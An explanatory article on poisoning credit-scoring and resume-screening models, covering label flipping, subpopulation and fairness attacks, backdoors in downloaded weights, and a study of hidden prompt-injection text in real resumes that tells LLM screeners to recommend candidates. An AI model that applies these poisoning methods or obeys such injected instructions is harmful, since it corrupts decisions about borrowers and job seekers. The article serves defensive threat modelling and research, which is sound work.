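# Poisoned training data and untrustworthy third-party models in credit scoring and resume screening

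## How predictive models learn and how an attacker can interfere

A predictive model outputs a score or class for a case, such as the chance that a loan applicant will default. Attackers can interfere with it through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training records to change what the model learns. In model poisoning, the attacker deliberately alters the model's structure, training code or weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its outputs). Credit scoring and resume screening are open to both attacks because lenders and employers build these models from past records, and many start from a third-party model, meaning one that another organisation trained or hosts. *COSAiS Use Cases*, a planning page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists both tasks among its examples of predictive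 AI.

Two imaginary organisations serve as running examples. A lender has records of 100,000 past loans, 10% of which defaulted, and trains a tree-based model on them. An employer downloads a text model and trains it further on 20,000 past applications.

### Learning from past loans

The lender starts with a table that has one row per loan. Most columns are features, which are facts the lender knew when the applicant applied, such as income, existing debt and recent late payments. One column is the label, which records the outcome the model learns to predict, in this case "repaid" or "defaulted". Someone has to decide what counts as a default. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) built US consumer credit models for the research group FinRegLab. They counted an account as defaulted if, within 12 months of opening, it fell at least 90 days behind or ended in a write-off,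 repossession, foreclosure or bankruptcy. Of the 211,237 accounts they trained on, 2.23% had defaulted, a much lower rate than the imaginary lender's.

Training searches for a function that turns features into a probability of default and fits the labels as closely as possible. A common way to measure the fit is to give each loan a penalty of −ln(p) if its label is "defaulted" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "repaid", where p is the predicted probability of default. Training lowers the total penalty over all the loans. If the model predicts a 2% probability of default for a loan labeled "repaid", the penalty is about 0.02. Changing only the label to "defaulted" raises the penalty to 3.9, nearly 200 times as large. The training algorithm will shift the function to reduce that penalty, whether the label is false or the loan unexpectedly defaulted.

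A decision tree fits the labels by sorting loans into groups with yes-or-no questions (is debt above 40% of income? any late payment in two years?) and giving each group its own default rate. A single tree is crude, so boosting methods such as XGBoost add up hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Zhao and Cochran's XGBoost model for credit bureau data used 1,414 trees and reached an AUC of 0.883, against 0.865 for logistic regression, the traditional scorecard method of adding up weighted features. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, and random guessing scores 0.5. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) also found that boosted trees and random forests, which average many separate trees, beat logistic regression and single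 trees. In *AI's impact on banking* (2025), Singh, Schupbach and colleagues report that tree-based models were the main type for credit scoring among 13 banks that took part in workshops with European supervisors, though they warn against generalising from such a small sample.

The lender turns the probability into a decision by setting a cut-off. Suppose it earns $150 on each repaid loan and loses $850 on each default. At a default risk of 15%, the expected gain (0.85 × $150) equals the expected loss (0.15 × $850), so the lender declines anyone whose score is above 15%. Zhao and Cochran simulated cut-offs of 3%, 5% and 7%, which they associate with prime, near-prime and subprime lenders. With the 15% cut-off, an attacker can get a borrower approved by moving the score from 16% to 14%, which is easier than making the borrower look safe.

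### Learning from past applications

Resumes are text, which fits badly into columns. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) describes a first generation of screening systems, from about 2010 to 2016, that turned resumes into columns by counting words and passed the counts to older methods such as random forests. The deep learning models that followed could use word order but needed large labelled datasets. Since about 2022, developers have turned to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of general text before they process a resume.

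The employer's 20,000 applications would be far too few for a model to learn English from, but the downloaded model has already learned it through pretraining. Its developer trained it on a large body of text, typically by making it predict missing or upcoming words. The employer then fine-tunes the model, which means training an existing model further on one's own data. It labels each past application "hired" or "not hired" and adds a small output layer that turns the model's internal numbers for a resume into a probability. It then trains the model to reduce a penalty, as the lender does, except that the weights start from the developer's values. As in the lender's case, a cut-off on the probability determines who gets an interview.

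The employer's labels are more subjective than the lender's. A default is an event with a date and a sum of money attached, while "hired" records a recruiter's judgement, so the decisions of a biased or bribed recruiter become part of the training data. The employer also starts with a model that someone else trained. It adjusts the weights using its 20,000 applications, but nobody at the company saw the text or the training code that produced the original weights. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) argues for open models that companies can run on their own machines in place of commercial services. Running the model locally keeps resumes inside the company and lets the employer inspect the model file, but it doesn't establish that the file is trustworthy.

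### Generative models in the same jobs

A generative model, which produces text, can do predictive work if it is prompted for a verdict. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) gives a model a job description and two resumes and has it pick the stronger match, with A, B or a tie as the only allowed answers. Much of the appeal for employers is that they don't have to collect thousands of labelled applications first.

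The case for language models is weaker when the data are tables of numbers. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 twelve labelled examples and asked it to predict default for 2,000 credit card clients. Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest trained on 24,000 clients, but it caught more of the defaulters (47% compared with 37%). Adding the forest's prediction to a shortened prompt raised Claude's AUC to 0.78. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) reviews earlier benchmarks on medical tables, where the older methods also did better.

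Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, attributed much of the models' poor performance to the number of columns in a table. Across 31 datasets, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew. They gave it no tools, so the result does not carry over to agents that can write and run code, which could simply fit a random forest. Plain prompting has performed poorly, which is one reason researchers build tabular foundation models. These are pretrained models that predict a row's label by reading labelled rows at prediction time, without training on them.

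For security purposes, labelled examples in a prompt are training data. The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker controls. If an attacker falsifies one of twelve examples, the rate is about 8%. The attacker would have to control more than 8,000 of the lender's loan records to reach the same rate.

### Poisoning and evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, places both data poisoning and model poisoning in the training stage. An attacker can poison the data by inserting or modifying training records, or poison the model by controlling it and its parameters, for instance as a supplier who adds malicious code. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) describes model poisoning broadly enough to include hidden backdoors, new biases and loss of performance.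 In the employer's case, the attacker could finish before the download starts by publishing altered weights under a plausible name.

In an evasion attack, the applicant alters only their own input at the moment of decision and leaves the model unchanged. A job seeker who pastes phrases from the advertisement into a resume is attempting evasion, and so is a borrower who inflates the income on the form. The technique can be very simple. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector in which attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Resume screeners may be open to equally simple changes. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that language-model screening is sensitive to changes in presentation that leave a candidate's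 competence the same.

Evasion and poisoning require different defences. Evasion affects one decision at a time and leaves the model unaltered, so the defence is to check each incoming application, for example by verifying the stated income. Poisoning changes the model for everyone who applies later, including people who submitted nothing false, so checking their applications will not help. The defender has to examine the training records or the model file, and probably retrain the model.

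A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a trigger, such as certain feature values or text. The attacker must plant the rule during training and then, once the model is in use, activate it with a credit or job application that contains the trigger.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to degrade the whole model. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack on availability, because a lender has to switch off a scorer that is wrong everywhere. One crude method is label flipping, which poisons the training data by giving records false outcomes. Vassilev and colleagues note that label flipping may require poisoning a large percentage of records to ruin a model, and that the damage usually shows up in ordinary performance measures such as accuracy and AUC. An attacker who hopes to profit would mind being noticed, though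 one with a grudge might not.

The other aim, called targeted poisoning, is to change chosen decisions and leave the rest alone. A single tree shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose one of the lender's groups, such as recently self-employed applicants with short credit histories, contains 400 past loans, of which 80 defaulted. The predicted risk is 20%, above the 15% cut-off, so the lender declines these applicants. If an attacker changes 40 of the 80 default labels to "repaid", the group's rate drops to 10% and the lender starts approving them. This alters 0.04% of the 100,000 loans in the table and lowers the overall default rate from 10% to 9.96%. The effect would be less clean in a boosted model, which pools information over many trees, but overall accuracy is still a poor way to find 40 false labels.

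An attacker can reverse the same method to get people declined. This may be harder to discover because a wrongly declined applicant leaves no repayment record to reveal the mistake, whereas a wrongly approved borrower eventually defaults. Credit data have this gap even without an attacker. Zhao and Cochran, for example, had no repayment records for people whose every application had failed. The employer has the same problem with candidates it never interviewed.

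Vassilev and colleagues list a third group of attacks, on privacy, which extract information from a model and leave its decisions as they were.

### Training, deployment and maintenance

A model is built in the training stage, used on live cases in the deployment stage, and monitored and updated in the maintenance stage. Vassilev and colleagues use the first two stages. NIST (2026) treats maintenance as a separate stage in its draft controls for predictive AI, which suits lending and hiring well because new batches of records arrive during maintenance.

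| Stage | What enters the lender's system | What enters the employer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100,000 loan records with labels; credit bureau data; software libraries | Downloaded weights; 20,000 applications with labels; software libraries |
| Deployment | Application forms; current credit bureau data | Resumes from the public |
| Maintenance | Outcomes of newer loans; library updates | Results of interviews and hires; new versions of the text model |

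The software used to build a model is an easily overlooked risk. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, points out that data-processing libraries and training frameworks run where the model is built, so a malicious one could reach the training data or the model's parameters. That library or framework may never appear in the finished product. A lender faces this risk even if it writes its own model and downloads no weights.

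Maintenance also connects evasion to poisoning. In NIST's resume-screening example, members of the public supply the input, and the employer updates the model after successful or unsuccessful interviews and hires. Padding a resume to get past the model is evasion. If the candidate gets the job, the employer's next update includes that resume with the label "hired", and the padding slightly influences what the model learns. Someone who submits applications to shape that update is poisoning the data, and can do so without access to the employer's computers.

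Attackers have used this route elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. The three incidents they document involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and none is from lending or hiring. In all three, the attackers submitted material after the system's release and relied on the system to learn from it. Tay was learning from users in real time, and Microsoft took it down within a day. According to Singh and colleagues, none of the 13 banks in the European workshops lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment. New records therefore reach the model only when the bank retrains it, which gives staff a chance to examine them first.

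## Finding who can alter the data or the model at each stage

A threat map is a written list of the people and organisations that could change what a model learns or how it decides. Making one takes four steps:

1. List every source of records, labels, code and weights.
2. Name everyone who can write to each source, including software accounts.
3. Estimate how many training records each of them could control.
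4. State what each of them would gain.

NIST includes threat modelling in its draft controls for predictive AI and assumes the same method applies whether the organisation or an outside vendor trains the model. The employer therefore has to map its supplier too. Software accounts belong in the second step because a training pipeline or an AI agent with write access can change records, as a clerk can. NIST's draft suggests giving each pipeline and service an identity that no other shares, which also helps staff trace a change to its source.

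For the third step, the share of the whole table that someone controls is a poor guide. In the earlier example of 400 self-employed borrowers, relabelling 20 of the 80 defaults as "repaid" would lower the group's default rate to the 15% cut-off. Someone who controls 0.02% of the lender's records may therefore control enough of them.

### What an attacker can control

Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers by six capabilities. An attacker with training data control can insert or modify training records. The label limit is whether they can also choose those records' labels. Model control is control over the weights, and source code control is control over the training algorithm or the libraries it uses. An attacker with testing data control can alter the cases that the finished model scores, such as loan forms or resumes. Query access lets them submit cases and see the results.

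Attacking the lender is much harder for someone who cannot edit labels. A clerk who can edit them has to change only 20 entries to make the self-employed group look safe. A fraud ring made up of borrowers controls what goes on the application form, but the label depends on whether the loan is repaid. The ring would have to add 134 loans to the group and repay every one, which would bring the group to 80 defaults among 534 loans, just under 15%. At the lender's margin of $150 a loan, this would pay the lender about $20,000. The ring would also need a way to get the loans, because the lender currently declines this group.

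According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. Attackers can also insert a backdoor by controlling the source code, particularly when an organisation outsources its training.

### The lender's map

Staff who can edit the loan table can alter the most data, since they can change the features and labels of all 100,000 records. They might do it for a bribe or to get cheap loans for friends. A labelling contractor can alter less, but its tampering is harder to detect. Suppose the lender pays an outside firm to label 2,000 unclear cases, such as loans in dispute or on a revised payment plan. The contractor controls 2% of the labels, and a false label would look like a difference of opinion.

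Brokers control what the forms contain. A broker who brought in 3,000 of the past loans has influenced 3% of the records, though not their outcomes. Because the broker earns commission on each approval, they have a reason to inflate incomes and little reason to care what the model learns from the inflated figures.

Data furnishers are the banks, card issuers and debt collectors that report accounts to credit bureaus. A dishonest or hacked furnisher can change the bureau files of its own customers, so it can alter a lender's training data only for customers who also borrowed from that lender. The bureau can change the columns it supplies for every borrower in the data. FINOS, a finance-industry group for open-source software, lists compromised credit references among the ways to poison a financial institution's model. Furnishers and bureaus can alter the labels only if the lender takes them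 from bureau files rather than from its own payment ledger.

Applicants with false identities contribute one record for each loan they obtain. A ring with 200 invented borrowers would supply 0.2% of the table and gain the money it borrowed.

### False identities and false disputes

A synthetic identity is an invented person assembled from real and made-up details. The *H1 2026 Update* (2026), a fraud report from the credit bureau TransUnion, estimates US lenders' potential losses to synthetic identities at $2.6 billion at the end of 2025, down from $3.1 billion a year earlier. The figure covers car loans, bank and store cards and unsecured personal loans, so total exposure may be higher.

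These borrowers often pay on time at first to build a believable history, then borrow as much as they can and disappear. Under the 12-month definition of default that Zhao and Cochran used, an invented borrower who pays for a year and disappears in the thirteenth month is labeled a good customer.

False disputes affect the features instead. In credit washing, someone gets a true but damaging entry removed from a credit file, for example by claiming that an identity thief ran up the debt. By the end of 2025, TransUnion counted $31.1 billion of charge-offs (debts that lenders had written off) hidden from US credit files in this and other ways, 28% more than a year before. Consumers initiated only $2.2 billion of it, or about 7%, although their part had grown by 138% in a year. TransUnion's *What is credit washing?* attributes 97% of charge-off suppressions to lenders, who hide entries when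 a dispute times out or as part of a debt settlement.

According to the same page, 31% of accounts opened after a false identity-theft claim were soon charged off, compared with 6% for consumers with no hidden entries. TransUnion sells a product that detects credit washing, so it benefits from large numbers, but the figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose 10,000 of the lender's past borrowers had files that looked clean, and 200 of those files had been washed. If the two groups default at 6% and 31%, the overall rate is 6.5%. A model trained on these files would score new applicants with clean-looking files at about 6.5%. That is slightly too high for the honest ones, whose risk is 6%, and far too low for those with washed files, whose risk is 31%. Most of the harm therefore comes from the false file being scored, and much less from the washed files in the training data.

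Many disputes over credit report entries are justified. NCLC (2026), a US consumer law centre, cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which one in five consumers had a verified error in their credit report and one in 20 had a serious one. However, American Banker's *Credit washing scams harm lenders and honest borrowers*, an opinion piece by someone who works with banks, estimates that over 95% of the disputes some banks receive are bogus. A filter should not be based on that estimate, because a lender that treats every disputed entry as an attack will turn away victims of identity theft.

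### The employer's map

Each applicant supplies one of the 20,000 past applications and wants an interview. A job platform that forwarded 8,000 applications handled 40% of the records. If the platform converts resumes to text before forwarding them, a dishonest employee or an intruder there could alter the text the model receives. The platform itself might gain by favouring candidates who pay for promotion.

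Recruiters control the labels. If ten of them recorded 2,000 outcomes each, any one could falsify up to 10% of the labels, far more than it takes to change decisions about a small group. The motive could be a friend's application or a payment from a recruitment agency. A recruiter can also corrupt the labels without falsifying an entry, by rejecting a good candidate and accurately recording "not hired".

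The text model's supplier set all the weights before the employer began fine-tuning, but it controls none of the 20,000 records. The attacker could be the supplier, one of its employees or someone who took over its account on a download site. A backdoor in the model would be more useful to an attacker than one in a single employer's data, since every company that uses the model might inherit it. The supplier would still need an accomplice to submit a resume containing the trigger. A malicious model file can also run harmful code when someone opens it.

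### Hidden text in real resumes

Barach (2026) observes in *ResumeShield* that an AI screener reverses the usual relationship between assessor and evidence, because the person being assessed supplies the document. Some applicants exploit this by adding text that software extracts but a human reader can't see, such as white letters on a white page.

The best evidence on how often this happens is *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a USENIX Security conference study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They examined 196,682 resumes from July 2019 to December 2025 on the recruitment platform hireEZ. Their detector first looked for text that was tiny or nearly the colour of its background, then used a language model to judge whether each passage was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1%.

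The true prevalence could be higher or lower than this estimate, though the paper calls it a conservative lower bound. Manual checks put the detector's precision at 86%, which would leave about 1,750 genuine cases. The authors also inspected 100 resumes that two detectors had passed as clean and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, up to about 3% of the resumes passed as clean could still contain hidden text, which would make the true prevalence several times higher.

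Very few of these applicants hid instructions to a model. In the two datasets that make up the sample, 90.5% and 95.7% of the flagged resumes contained only hidden professional content, mostly lists of skills. The rest, roughly 140 resumes or one in 1,400 of the whole sample, included an instruction, such as a demand to recommend the candidate. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, and hidden keywords also work on ordinary keyword matching.

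In the dataset with the longer history, the share of resumes with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University's account of the study, reports a sevenfold rise in the number of these resumes between July 2024 and November 2025. The platform was receiving many more resumes, so the count could rise while the share fell. The share matters more for training data, though the count affects the workload of whoever reviews the flagged files. Kingery adds that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

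Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text worked. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did so in a laboratory, using LinkedIn profiles and job postings, and reported the results in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. Some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, but any rise on a three-level scale counted as a success. An attack could therefore succeed by moving a candidate from "not a match" to "potential match", which might win an interview but is still far from a job offer.

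If the employer's past applications resemble the hireEZ sample, about 200 of the 20,000 contain hidden text. Unless someone removes it, that text enters the training data along with whatever label the recruiter recorded.

### The two maps in one table

The first signs below are prompts for investigation, and most of them also have innocent explanations.

| Stage | Entry point | Attacker | Effect | First sign |
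|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Lender's loan labels | Staff or labelling contractor | A risky group looks safe, or a safe group risky | Labels disagree with the payment ledger |
| Training | Broker's application forms | Broker | The model learns from inflated incomes | One broker's clients default more often than their scores predict |
| Training | Credit bureau files | Consumer making a false dispute, furnisher or intruder at the bureau | Old debts vanish from the features | An entry in an earlier copy of the file is missing from the new one |
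| Training | Downloaded weights | Supplier or someone who replaced the file | Backdoor or bias in every later decision | Often none; a replaced file may differ from the publisher's copy |
| Training | Training code and libraries | Staff, contractor or library maintainer | Altered records or weights | A code change that nobody can explain |
| Deployment | Loan application | Borrower with a synthetic identity | A loan to someone who doesn't exist | Several applicants share a phone number or address |
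| Deployment | Resume | Applicant | An undeserved high score | Extracted text that is invisible on the page |
| Maintenance | Outcomes of new loans | Fraud ring | Invented borrowers count as good customers | Similar accounts stop paying soon after the default window closes |
| Maintenance | Interview and hiring results | Recruiter | The model favours or rejects chosen candidates | One recruiter's decisions differ from colleagues' on similar resumes |
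| Maintenance | New version of the text model | Supplier or intruder | A new backdoor or bias | Scores on a fixed set of old resumes shift |

### How likely is deliberate poisoning?

Most of the people in these maps who are known to supply false information are committing fraud for their own gain. Borrowers with synthetic identities want money, consumers who file false disputes want a cleaner record, and applicants who hide keywords are trying to evade the screening model. Their false records contaminate the training data as a side effect, as do honest mistakes and lenders' suppression of entries for business reasons. None of the figures on credit files or resumes measures deliberate poisoning.

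This fits the view of Vassilev and colleagues that poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of practitioners, also supports this view. It notes that most research papers on poisoning assume the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Only 4.7% of the survey's sample had both the accessible training data and the accessible test data that a backdoor requires.

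That last figure is less reassuring for an employer that retrains its model on the resumes it has screened. Applicants write both the test inputs and part of the training data, so the combination that was rare in the survey is built into the system, although recruiters still decide the labels. A lender that retrains on its own loans is in a similar position, but borrowers have far less freedom when filling in a form than job applicants have when writing a resume.

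Recent industry surveys are weak evidence that poisoning is common. IO (2025), which sells compliance software, reported that 26% of the organisations it surveyed in the UK and US had suffered data poisoning in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* gives the sample as 3,000 security leaders. The figure relies on the respondents' own judgement. Careful targeted poisoning leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so it would be surprising if a quarter of organisations had both suffered it and noticed. Some may have counted ordinary bad data or an intrusion that never reached a model. A survey by the security company Darktrace measured concerns rather than incidents, with 34% of respondents naming threats to model integrity, such as poisoning, among their top concerns and 23% naming risks in the AI supply chain.

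An organisation can still rank its entry points without knowing the true rate of attack. The lender should look first at who can edit labels, because 20 unnoticed edits can change decisions for a whole group, and so few people can make them that the lender can list them by name. The employer should start with its recruiters' outcome records and the downloaded model weights. Hidden text in resumes is much more common than tampering with either is known to be, but each applicant controls only one record, and hidden text leaves evidence in the file.

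## What false records in the training data do to decisions

False records change a decision by distorting the outcomes recorded for similar cases. Suppose the lender's table contains 200 past loans to one segment, a group of borrowers with similar features, and 40 of them defaulted. The 20% default rate is above the 15% cut-off, so the lender declines new applicants from the segment. Someone with write access to the table then adds 100 invented loans to the segment, all labeled "repaid". The apparent default rate falls to 40 in 300, or 13.3%, and the lender starts approving these applicants. Their real risk is still 20%, so the lender loses an average of $50 on each loan. The default rate for the whole table falls only from 10% to 9.99%.

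### How a false record moves the score

In logistic regression, each record pulls the predicted risk towards its own label. If "defaulted" counts as 1 and "repaid" as 0, the strength of the pull is the gap between label and prediction. This gap is the size of the training penalty's slope with respect to the log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up its features. At a predicted risk of 20%, each of the 160 repaid loans pulls down with a strength of 0.2 and each of the 40 defaults pulls up with 0.8. Both sides total 32, so the prediction stays at 20%. The 100 invented loans, labelled "repaid", add 20 to the downward side, and the predicted risk p falls until 260 × p equals 40 × (1 − p), which again gives 13.3%.

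A decision tree gets the same answer by counting records, provided it puts the segment in its own group. Logistic regression can get that answer only if some column identifies the segment. Otherwise, the false records have to shift weights that also apply to applicants outside the segment.

Defaults are rarer than repayments, so each invented default shifts a segment's default rate more than an invented repayment does. It therefore takes fewer false records to get people declined than approved. Lowering the rate in the segment of 200 loans from 20% to just under the 15% cut-off requires 67 invented repayments, while 12 invented defaults are enough to raise the rate in another segment of the same size from 10% to 15.1%.

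The poisoned model may even score higher than the clean one on an accuracy test. Suppose the lender tests both on 20,000 untouched loans, including 40 from the segment, 8 of which defaulted. The clean model declines all 40, and if a decline counts as a prediction of default, it is wrong about the 32 that were repaid. The poisoned model approves all 40 and is wrong about the 8 that defaulted. Its measured accuracy is therefore 0.12 percentage points higher, even though the lender loses money by using it.

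### Damaging the whole model

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to spoil predictions for everyone, so the attacker has to outweigh true records in every segment. If an attacker flips a share f of all labels at random, a segment with a true default rate of r appears to have a rate of r + f(1 − 2r). When f is 5%, or 5,000 of the lender's labels, a 10% segment looks like 14% and a 20% segment looks like 23%. Riskier segments still rank above safer ones, so AUC might barely change. But somebody would notice the attack, because the overall recorded default rate jumps from 10% to 14% and the lender starts declining people whose true risk is only a little above 11%.

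Attackers can do more damage with each false record by choosing its values carefully. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked linear regression this way, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features. They used 1,400 records from each of three datasets to predict interest rates at the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and house prices. False records made up between 4% and 20% of the training data. In the worst case, the model's mean squared error rose to 155.7 times its clean value. With 20% false records, one version of the attack changed the doses of half the patients by about 139%. With 8% false records, it changed them by 75%.

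The loan data was harder to damage. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this is because interest rates don't follow a straight line, so the clean model's error was already high and the genuine records were too scattered for false ones to stand out much further. This is only mildly reassuring for lenders, because the model predicted interest rates, not defaults. A quick attack that needed little knowledge of the model also did well on the loan data, and in one case beat the best of the slower, more carefully calculated attacks by 11%.

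Research on indiscriminate poisoning still assumes large numbers of false records. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) adds 5% to 20% false records and lets them take values that no real record could have, so its results are a worst case. In the lender's table, even 5% would mean inventing 5,000 loans. The 2018 paper's defence, which leaves the worst-fitting records out of training, suits this kind of attack better than the 200-loan example, where the invented repayments fit the segment better than its real defaults do.

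### Poisoning one group

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, lists targeted label flipping among the threats to credit scoring. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) had already described the general approach, in which the attacker targets a kind of person. The attacker doesn't need to know who will apply later, and the applicants don't need to do anything unusual. The attack succeeds if the model's error rate is high for the targeted group and almost unchanged for everyone else.

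One test on tabular data used UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,843 people, to train a small neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could not see the training data but had similar records, which they sorted into 100 clusters of similar people. They then added records from one cluster to the training data with the wrong label. With two false records for every genuine one, accuracy fell by 66.7 percentage points in the worst-hit cluster and by an average of 36.7 points in the five worst-hit clusters. Accuracy for people outside the targeted cluster fell by about 1.4 points.

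The paper reports 48 false records in the worst case, but that seems to be the number of genuine ones, which would make the false ones about 96. Either number is a tiny fraction of the dataset. But these results come from the most vulnerable of 100 clusters, and such small groups leave few people to test on. Jagielski and colleagues also tested a version in which the attacker chose groups by education, race and gender. In that version, doubling the number of false records reduced the damage to the worst-hit group from 46.7 points to 25. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy for Black women who had finished high school from 91.4% to 76.7%.

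The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, no defence can reliably stop such an attack. If n records are divided into k separate groups, and the learning method decides about each group using only that group's records, an attacker can add at most n/k false records and make training produce a different model from the one clean data would have given, more than half the time. The smallest group has at most n/k records, and if the attacker adds a copy of each with the opposite label, the data gives no way to tell the true records in that group from the false ones. With 100,000 loans in 500 segments, the attacker needs at most 200 false loans.

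Real models don't fit these assumptions perfectly. Even with two false records for every genuine one, no group's accuracy fell to zero in the experiments. More importantly, the proof covers only defences that involve no human input. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a diverse, carefully checked validation set could reveal an attack, though the defender would have to know which groups to examine. The lender's payment ledger is an even better source of outside information, because an invented loan has no payments behind it. The employer can check whether someone it recorded as "hired" ever joined, but not whether a rejected candidate deserved the job.

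### Which models are easiest to steer

An attacker can easily change one person's score if it depends on only a few training records. Logistic regression uses the same feature weights for all applicants, and thousands of records determine each weight, so a few false ones change it little. A random forest fits the records near each applicant much more closely. With common default settings, each tree keeps splitting until all the loans in a final group, or leaf, have the same label. Each tree trains on a random sample of the records, and any given record appears in about 63% of these samples.

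If an attacker adds an exact copy of an applicant's record, labeled "defaulted", to a random forest's training data, the 63% of trees that include the copy will place the applicant in the same leaf and predict default. The forest averages its trees, so the predicted risk is at least 63%. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) found that one such copy reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of those from CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, and 1.8% of those from logistic regression. A lender can reduce the effect by requiring more records in each leaf, but this makes the model cruder. In a leaf with 200 loans and 40 defaults, for example, one false record of repayment lowers the default rate only from 20% to 19.9%.

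Boosted trees are vulnerable to false labels because each new tree concentrates on the errors that remain. A false label that contradicts those of similar records keeps a strong influence on later trees, while records the model already predicts well lose influence. Small learning steps and shallow trees limit how closely the model can fit any one record. *ITBoost* (2026) found that leading boosting methods got steadily worse as label noise increased in one dataset, and attributed this to their reliance on the size of prediction errors.

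Scattered false labels can harm a random forest less than logistic regression, because their effects partly cancel out when the forest averages many trees. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in a collection of handwritten digits. Logistic regression lost 7.1 points of accuracy and a random forest lost 0.8. Forests aren't always this robust. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest's accuracy fell almost in a straight line until about 60% of labels were false, while a gradient boosting model was more robust. Neither result is strong evidence of what happens to a single applicant whom an attacker has targeted. Attacks designed for trees are fairly recent. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) presents the first one that uses full knowledge of the tree and extends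 it to random forests, but leaves boosted trees and targeted attacks to future work.

An employer faces a similar choice about how much local detail its text model should fit. Jagielski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on 12,500 film reviews to tell positive from negative. When they retrained only its last layers, two false reviews for every genuine one reduced accuracy in the five worst-hit groups by an average of 6 percentage points. When they retrained the whole model, the loss was 30 points, while accuracy on other reviews fell by less than one point. Without false reviews, however, retraining only the last layers gave lower accuracy than retraining the whole model (88.9% versus 91.3%). Results may differ for resumes, but an employer could run the same comparison on its own data before deciding how much of the model to retrain.

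### Poisoning for unfairness between groups

Some attackers might want to widen the gap between groups, either to shut people out or to discredit the organisation that uses the model. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, developed an early attack of this kind. It calculates false records that make the model favour one group over another without greatly reducing its accuracy. They tested it on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a set of records on 6,167 US offenders that is widely used in fairness research, so their results don't come from credit or hiring.

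One measure Solans and colleagues discuss is the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 suggests unfair treatment. Their attack increased disparities with a modest loss of accuracy. When they used false records designed for logistic regression against other models, decision trees and random forests were less affected. An attacker who couldn't see the model got erratic results once false records exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes dropped enough to reveal the attack.

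In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) attacked models trained on German Credit, a public dataset that describes people by 20 attributes and labels their credit good or bad. They also attacked models trained on COMPAS and a survey of drug use. Gender was the sensitive attribute. Their simpler attack adds false records that closely resemble genuine ones of the same gender but have the opposite label. Their stronger attack adds records calculated to tie the decision to gender as closely as possible. For comparison, they ran an older attack aimed only at accuracy, which did a lot of damage to accuracy but little to fairness. A lender that monitors only one of these measures therefore can't assume it would notice an attack on the other.

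Newer attacks also work on decision trees. The attack in Chan and Tong's *Adversarial Bias* (2025) widened the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions on German Credit by 78 percentage points for logistic regression and 64 points for a decision tree. The older attack from Mehrabi and colleagues widened it by at most 37 points for logistic regression and not at all for the tree. But Chan and Tong's figures come from adding as many false records as there were genuine ones, 800 in all, and accuracy fell by more than 20 points in both models. They describe their attack as stealthy if nobody monitors fairness, but at that scale the drop in accuracy would reveal it anyway.

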